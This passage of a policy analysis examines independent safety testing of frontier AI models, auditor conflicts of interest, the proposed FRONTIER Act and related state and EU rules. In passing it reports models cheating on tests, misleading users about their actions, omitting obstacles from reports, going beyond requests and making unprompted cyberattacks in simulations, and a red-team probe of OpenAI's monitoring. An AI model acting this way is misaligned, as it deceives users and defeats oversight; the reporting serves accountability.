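Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked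 intellectual property. He denied leaking any.

OpenAI rejects this account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said on X that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it remained committed to outside evaluators. It also told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI referred to a further breach of trust without saying whether it had told the employees what it was.

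The public statements don't settle who is right. OpenAI's accusation is general, and the employees can only infer the company's motive. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and an outside tester's report could well contain secrets. But the dismissals could affect testing even if OpenAI's motive was legitimate. Embedded evaluators learn a lot by talking to staff, and staff who have just seen three colleagues dismissed over contacts with outsiders may say less. The three warned in a joint letter that their former colleagues were afraid to speak.

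They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but it has not done so. METR's *Updates* lists a study published on 22 October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

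The new agreements are narrower than what Altman had promised. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them short pilots with access "nothing like employee level", and notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR, which had proposed a much broader survey, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

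Apollo's terms are more encouraging. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A month earlier, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which makes sense because a worried employee would be unlikely to speak freely if the employer then had to confirm what they said.

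### Arthur Andersen and the auditors of Gujarat

Financial auditing has a much longer history of clients paying the people who check them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 it collected about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron had hidden large debts in partnerships outside its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen saw signs of fraud and ignored them to keep a valuable client.

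Andersen's reputation did not restrain it, even though the Enron scandal destroyed the firm. Supporters of voluntary testing expect reputation to restrain AI auditors. The accounting profession's existing ban on audit fees that depend on the result did not restrain Andersen either, because the firm could lose future business over an unfavorable audit even if no contract clause said so.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. The other plants kept the old system.

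Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians did back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

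The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. The reduction suggests that honest reports changed behaviour when a regulator was there to act on them.

The researchers tested the changes as a single package, so their results don't separate the effect of each one. A rough calculation suggests why the changes might reinforce one another. Suppose an auditor expects to earn 50 from a client over the coming years and will lose it all by reporting a violation. If it hides the violation, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing 200 in other work, an average loss of 10, so hiding is more profitable. If back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 30%, the average loss is 60, and reporting is more profitable. If the next job is assigned by lot from a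 central pool, the auditor loses nothing by reporting, so even a 5% chance of exposure makes reporting the better choice.

### Which remedies would work for AI

OpenAI says that it never pays for a particular result, so banning such payments would change little, as Andersen's case also suggests. Banning other business between tester and developer would do more. The United States took a similar approach to auditors after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and set up a body to inspect them. Companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors must choose them. The White House accord calls for a similar board committee but does not specify whether it will pick the auditor. Letting the committee do so would be an easy improvement.

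Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period so that none became too attached to one company. Miles Brundage of AVERI has also raised pooled industry funding as an option.

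A pool would stop a developer from rewarding a friendly tester directly. But developers would still supply the money, and as a group they might prefer lenient testers, so it would be crucial that whoever runs the fund is independent. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, testers dependent on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". The licensing that Fathom advocates adds a penalty that a pool lacks, but it does not by itself stop a developer from choosing the most agreeable licensee.

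Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own testers, but it is harder to arrange for AI than for factory pollution audits in Gujarat, where many auditors could take the same measurements. Only a few organisations can test for loss of control or for biological weapons knowledge, and a lottery among all testers might send a biology specialist to assess a monitoring system. A lottery among the qualified testers in each field would be more sensible, though some fields may have only two or three.

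Back-checks look more practical. A second tester, perhaps a government institute, could repeat a sample of the first tester's capability tests on the same model if the developer kept that model available. Judgements about a company's culture or internal monitoring would be much harder to review, because a second team would need similar access and might reasonably disagree.

These payment reforms would not help a tester if the developer refuses it access or limits what it can examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, so independent auditors would not have made it effective.

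METR's terms with Anthropic are a reasonable starting point for frontier testing, because the public can at least find out when METR disputes a redaction. Testers should also disclose who set their scope, what they asked to see and were refused, and whether any company withdrew. Developers can agree to all this by contract, as Anthropic partly has. But Gyges's objection still applies, because a developer could end the contract if it disliked what the tester published, and only an outside authority could prevent that.

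## How testing has entered the law

No American law yet stops a developer from ending a tester's contract over an unwelcome report, but testing has influenced policymakers in other ways. Alarming test results can prompt them to act. They can also copy a practice that testers and developers already follow, such as writing a safety framework, which sets out a developer's own rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. Or they can give a testing body an official role, as President Trump did in June 2026 when he put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models the government should review.

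In 2026, federal officials forced a model off the market without any agreed test. California's law adopted much of the paperwork of safety testing but did not require third-party tests.

### From Utah to the White House

At the start of 2026 the White House was fighting state AI safety legislation, including Utah's HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. On 12 February the administration told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead, according to the same outlet's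 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let only selected organisations use it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in AI policy from that announcement. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, cited Mythos as a reason for supporting federal legislation.

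CAISI announced its three new agreements with developers on 5 May. Mythos may have hurried them along, but the first two dated from 2024.

In May, Trump dropped a broader executive order that he had been due to sign on the 21st. He said he did not like "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts.

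### The June executive order

The order called for classified benchmarks to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director would use them to decide which models were "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, so the definition will have to come from the classified process.

Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary review. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government early access, and help officials choose the trusted partners that will receive the model next. The 30 days run before the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release, so a customer can't assume that the government reviewed the version on sale.

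This is the clearest American example so far of officials giving testers a duty, but the public will learn little from it. Even developers will see the results only "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for the NSA to tell a developer whether its model is covered, and a developer can hardly dispute a finding based on classified records. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the reviews may build on CAISI's evaluations. CAISI's evaluations also cover biological and chemical weapons, whereas the order's benchmarks measure only hacking.

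The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and disclaims any power to require a licence for a new model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime" and objects that officials improvised with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

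### Did results or incidents move policy?

Mythos is the best evidence that a test result can change policy. White House officials who had opposed Utah's safety bill in February were designing a federal review by May, in response to what a model could do rather than to harm it had caused. This was not a complete reversal, because the White House had objected to the bill partly as a state law and still prefers federal rules.

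But the alarm came from the developer, Anthropic, whose announcement Bullock credits. Outside testers may have made officials readier to believe it, but no third-party report seems to have had a comparable effect. CAISI has published so little of what it found that it could hardly have alarmed the public. The subject of the result also mattered, since no similar order followed when Anthropic began applying special safeguards against biological weapons in 2025.

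The attack on Hugging Face and the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's evaluation came to light in July, too late to explain the main federal bill. Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had released a first draft in June that already included licensed outside verifiers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft followed a new safety bill in Illinois and the White House order.

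The two incidents strengthened the push for compulsory testing and prompted the wording on hacking in the White House accord of 29 September. Both happened during tests, which also produced some of the warnings.

On this evidence, a developer's own test result started the change in federal policy, and later incidents broadened support for it and shaped its wording. Third-party findings have had less visible effect, though most of the resulting proposals would give third parties more work.

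### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have made CAISI a regulator by moving it out of its parent agency, authorising $100 million a year for it, and putting it in charge of the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House in July, does not mention CAISI and would give those duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The under secretary could still ask CAISI for help, as both would belong to the Commerce Department, but the bill would give CAISI, the country's main civilian testing body, no role or budget.

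The bill applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning. It sorts these developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, covering its risk assessments and how far it used a third party. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours.
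- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must register, publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also retain a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO).

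A company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion, spent most of it on training and sold nothing would therefore stay in the bottom tier, with no framework or audit required, even though it might be using the most dangerous model in the country internally.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers keep getting the same abilities out of less computing power, as they have for years, some dangerous models will fall below 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

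### The auditor and the verifier

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the way the company monitors and reduces risk are good enough. For example, if a framework commits a company to testing for weapons knowledge once a year and the company does so, the auditor would report that it had complied. But if the company releases a new model every month, the IVO could report that it needs to test far more often.

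The auditor would have access to the developer's records, systems and staff. The bill would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the audit's result. Whether this would stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, given their business ties, depends on how officials and courts read "financial interest".

The rules for verifiers are stricter. A verifier must report at least every six months to the department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the wording before officials see it. The company then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about any weaknesses, and the verifier has seven days to give its opinion of that response. If the verifier concludes that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must file a further report within seven days.

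Developers would publish redacted versions. State and federal attorneys general could ask the under secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad, which goes beyond METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions. A company that refused to let a verifier see its records could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. This largely answers the complaint that developers can dismiss their testers, but the bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one that also holds a licence.

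A verifier does not have to examine a model before its release. A company could launch a model the week after a report and sell it for almost six months before the next report, unless the department ordered a special assessment or the verifier saw a reason to report sooner.

It is also unclear what happens when a company ignores a recommendation. Bullock criticised the June draft because a developer that hired an auditor and opened its files might not have to change anything. The July bill requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But its list of punishable violations covers failures to hire, cooperate, respond and publish, and does not clearly include refusing to fix the problem.

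### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

A verifier would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $40 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 in 100 chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the risk is acceptable. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss rises to $50 billion, which exceeds the benefits and makes the risk unacceptable. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities, and two competent verifiers could easily choose different ones.

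The standard also sets no maximum risk, and it allows more risk for more useful models. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits would pass even at a risk of 1 in 20. Lawmakers may well want that, since a blanket limit could keep a valuable medical model off the market, but it gives the developer a reason to overestimate the benefits. The bill does not specify who should check those estimates.

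The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence over obsolete methods or models that fail this standard, and also if its plan was misleading, it seriously departed from the plan, it is no longer independent of the AI industry, or it fails in its other duties under the bill. Expert panels could advise on these decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

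### Penalties and emergency orders

Most violations by developers would each carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company that just qualifies as very large, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so one violation could cost it about a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same penalty would be less than 1%.

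The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional emergency order on a preliminary judgement that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect when the company received it and lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later models trained largely on its outputs by anyone bound by the order. Breaking either kind of order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

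Test results play a surprisingly small part in this. Before making a final finding, officials must apply any assessment methods the Secretary has published that bear on the danger, but if there are none, no test is needed. A provisional order never requires a test. That is sensible in an emergency, but without published methods a final order could rest on the same kind of improvised judgement that Bullock criticised in June.

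Companies would get some protection in return. A developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Nobody in the federal government, including the president, could use any other process to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Had this been law in June, Anthropic might have sued over the Fable restriction, and the government would probably have replied that it was controlling exports for a less serious reason.

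### Overriding the states

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the bill is very likely meant to override existing laws too, despite the word "new." States could still pass laws that apply to everyone, protect children, regulate the companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

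This version is narrower than the June draft, which would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, but it has no end date. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to drop the June clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the override would start at once while the market for private verifiers would take years to build. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 July 2027, states would lose their powers that day. The department's licensing rules would be due by 28 December 2027, and even if it licensed a capable verifier that same day, no company would need to have one until 28 December 2028. The published frameworks and annual audits would not be due until July 2028, so for a year California could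 not enforce its framework rules and the federal ones would not yet bind anyone.

### After the midterm elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its committees on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and showed the bill still in committee in September. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

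They will do so in a different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of whether voters want outside testing.

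According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Trahan released an outline on 19 November but had not published the full text by the end of the month.

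Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". That could be difficult because Illinois and the federal bill both require an audit but word the requirement differently and use different auditors. A court might have to compare the two clause by clause.

The Democrats also lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, a Republican state legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed about most things, but none predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

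### What the states copied

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice that METR, a testing organization then called ARC Evals, helped invent. In September 2023 it urged developers to commit in advance to what they would do if a test found a dangerous ability. Anthropic published such a policy the same month, and other developers followed.

California turned the practice into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a design in which companies choose their own risk practices but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The aim was to produce evidence to help legislators write better rules later.

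New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, with transparency clauses that Bullock considers substantially identical to California's. The June federal draft took some of its wording almost verbatim from California's law. The FRONTIER Act also seems to borrow from Illinois, because both texts require an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit".

Small differences in wording can matter. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a company could presumably write that it rarely uses them. The federal bill would require a developer to explain how it "carries out" such assessments, which assumes that it does them.

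California's law also sets no minimum quality for frameworks. Bullock cites xAI, which complied with the law using a framework that describes its practices briefly and in general terms. New York's financial regulator can write some rules under the RAISE Act, which might help, but Bullock doubts it could regulate Californian software companies in much depth. The federal bill would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

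Illinois went furthest by requiring independent audits, though these had not begun when Bullock wrote in July. An audit can examine a company's conduct without testing its models, so the requirement is consistent with NPR's finding that no law requires third-party evaluation. The developer will hire and pay the auditor, and the law doesn't explicitly authorize any state agency to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient with clients, with only the threat of a lawsuit to discourage it.

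These laws all adopt the documentation that surrounds testing, but none specifies a test. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives a good reason in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Matt Schruers, who runs a trade group for technology companies, made a similar point at the December panel, saying that lawmakers should define what an audit measures, and against what standard, before requiring one. His members would gain from a long delay, but the question is fair, and Illinois has not really answered it.

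### Anthropic's draft and the European code

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

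Critics of Anthropic's draft have a point about blocking models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before acting. The draft also seems inconsistent with Dario Amodei's call in June for the government to have the power to block unacceptable models. The court requirement does protect companies from officials who act for political reasons, which Anthropic has reason to worry about given its long legal fight with the Pentagon. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

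The European Union relies on a voluntary code backed by a binding law. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce the risks, and signing the code of practice is the simplest way to show that they do. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to a safe one or they look for evaluators and find none. Several large American developers signed the code when it came out in 2025, but Meta refused.

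While testers are scarce, many developers could avoid outside testing through the exception for those who search for a tester and fail to find one. But unlike the American states, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw it. Signatories also promise not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, although they set the criteria themselves.

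| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Is outside testing required? | Who does it? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force | No, developers volunteer | The NSA with other agencies, perhaps using CAISI's work | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee, with a rewrite under way | Yes: a yearly audit for large developers, plus an assessment at least every six months for very large ones | An auditor the developer hires, and a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Not by itself; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
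| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October, under revision | Apparently, since it provides for outside evaluators | Evaluators without a government licence | Only if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, but large developers must describe their approach to it | Whoever the developer chooses | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | No, with terms close to California's | Whoever the developer chooses | No |
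| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, but audits had not begun by July | Yes, an independent audit | An auditor the developer hires and pays | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, backed by the AI Act | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable or the Commission demands a withdrawal |

More states may soon join the list. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill that the White House helped to stop, unseated a state senator in a June primary and plans to bring the bill back next session. He told the December panel that Utah legislators were considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. A strict Utah law could stand alongside the federal one if Congress adopts Trahan's new approach, but probably not under the July version.

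## Whether required testing would delay releases or shut out smaller firms

Opponents of compulsory testing predict that it would slow American developers while China catches up, and that only the largest companies could afford it. A release could slip because the tests take time, because the developer has to wait for qualified testers, or because it has to fix what they find. The requirement causes the delays from testing and waiting, but usually not the delays from repairs, because a developer that found the same fault itself would need just as long to fix it. The exception is a false alarm, which makes a developer spend time on a fault that doesn't exist.

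### Releases held back in 2026

In 2026, developers or officials held back or withdrew at least four models over safety or security. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone in June, so the public waited about two months for one. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic acted on its own measurements, and neither its decision nor the White House's request not to widen access seems to have been based on an outside tester's finding.

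The export order that took Fable 5 off the market days after its launch is poor evidence of how burdensome testing is, because officials issued it without an agreed test.

GPT-5.6 is the closest example of a delay caused by testing. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted partners instead of the public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reports that the group had about 20 partners and that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by 8 July, after weeks of government testing. The extra wait was therefore about 12 days, and officials used part of it to finish their review process.

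The request seems to have come from general concern rather than a test result. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, Kundu (2026) reports that two White House offices had raised national security concerns and that officials feared cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. On the day the limited preview began, METR published its finding that the model cheated on tests, with no visible effect on the timing. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked having the government pick OpenAI's customers.

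In the clearest case of a developer stopping its own release, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The company had been aiming for an October release, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). In internal tests, the model misled users about its actions more than its predecessor did and was more willing to go beyond what they asked for. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers.

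UK AISI published a study on the day OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the study covered an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations far more often than two older OpenAI models. The study may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but nobody has reported that it or any other outside finding was the deciding factor in the cancellation.

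OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Compared with an October launch, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer. OpenAI used that time for repairs and would have needed it under any testing law that caught the same faults.

It is less clear how well the repairs worked. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, in which OpenAI rates the new model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. OpenAI decided for itself that the replacement was good enough, and a law requiring an outside opinion at that point might have delayed the release by a few weeks.

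### Time spent on the tests

Testers already get some time with most leading models, so a mandate would add only the time the law required beyond that. The newsletter writer miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks. An American law with that minimum would have added two weeks to METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 and more than three weeks to UK AISI's time with Opus 4.6.

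Those are upper limits, because testing can overlap with the developer's own preparations. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. A developer that hands over a nearly finished model early enough may lose no time, although the version it sells could then differ from the one tested.

When testing is voluntary and time is short, developers usually release on schedule with less testing. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch and declined to give a formal assessment because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic launched the model on schedule. If testing were required, some releases would be delayed until results were ready, which supporters would regard as the purpose of the law.

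Developers could also shorten testing by giving testers more access to their models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Lifting the cap would take some of the developer's computing power, but testers would finish the same work in fewer days. Under a voluntary system, developers have little reason to do this, since the release date doesn't depend on the testers finishing.

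The longest wait in a leading federal proposal is in Gottheimer's bill, which would give the NSA up to 60 days. A fixed wait delays each release but doesn't make releases less frequent. If a developer finishes a model every 40 days and each one spends 30 days in review, customers still get a new model every 40 days, but each arrives 30 days later than it otherwise would. That delay could matter in a close race with a foreign rival that skips the review, but it is much smaller than the slowdown opponents describe, as long as reviewers can start on time.

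### The queue for testers

CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. Donors may spread their commitments over several years, so the comparison probably overstates the growth in METR's yearly income.

Staff numbers are growing too, from a low base. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written partly for its donors, describes strong interest from candidates and says METR has hired researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. New researchers still need to learn the work, and the developers whose models they test can usually pay them more.

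Commercial testing is also growing. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, has gone from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. But its customers want to know whether a model does legal or financial work properly, and testing for that takes different skills from testing for weapons knowledge. Kevin Werbach, who directs a centre on accountable AI at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the supply of evaluators was "not robust enough right now".

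The shortage is worst in certain specialities. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside teams that examined GPT-5, including one from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Three teams measured hacking ability and three measured biological dangers; CAISI and UK AISI did both. Only METR tested whether the model could automate AI research.

The demand for testing depends on whether a mandate covers models or companies. Anthropic made at least seven launches between February and September 2026, counting paired models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one. Suppose six developers each launched eight covered models a year, slightly below that pace, and each model needed four weeks of a team's time in each speciality. Each speciality would then need 192 team-weeks a year, or four teams working 48 weeks each. Nearly that many teams already exist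 for hacking and biology, though they have other duties. There are far fewer for automated AI research.

Four fully booked teams would still produce queues, because developers tend to launch close together. If three models reach a single team in the same week, the last developer waits eight weeks for its four-week test to start. Spare capacity would prevent this, but somebody would have to pay testers while they are idle. A government institute can keep them on salary more easily than a nonprofit that depends on donations. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May with a budget of $10 million a year, so narrow tests of what a model can do are clearly feasible.

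Realistic security tests cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious software flaws that nobody has made public, known as zero-days. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 50 of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, up to about a third of METR's 2024 contributions. Testers who report the flaws to the software's makers also can't keep using those questions once the makers fix them.

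The FRONTIER Act covers companies, so it would need far fewer assessments. If seven companies each had to retain a licensed verifier that reported twice a year, there would be 14 reports a year. None would delay a release, since the bill doesn't require developers to wait for a report.

The bill could also require companies to retain a verifier before enough verifiers are available. The duty would begin a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so a single verifier with room for one client would start the one-year countdown for every very large developer. A company that couldn't find a verifier in time could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the section that imposes the duty has no exception for a shortage. Congress could fix this by starting the countdown only when there is enough capacity for all the companies covered. The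 bill does let verifiers subcontract specialised work, so several could use SecureBio for biology, but they would then all be limited by how quickly SecureBio's staff could work.

### Which companies the thresholds would catch

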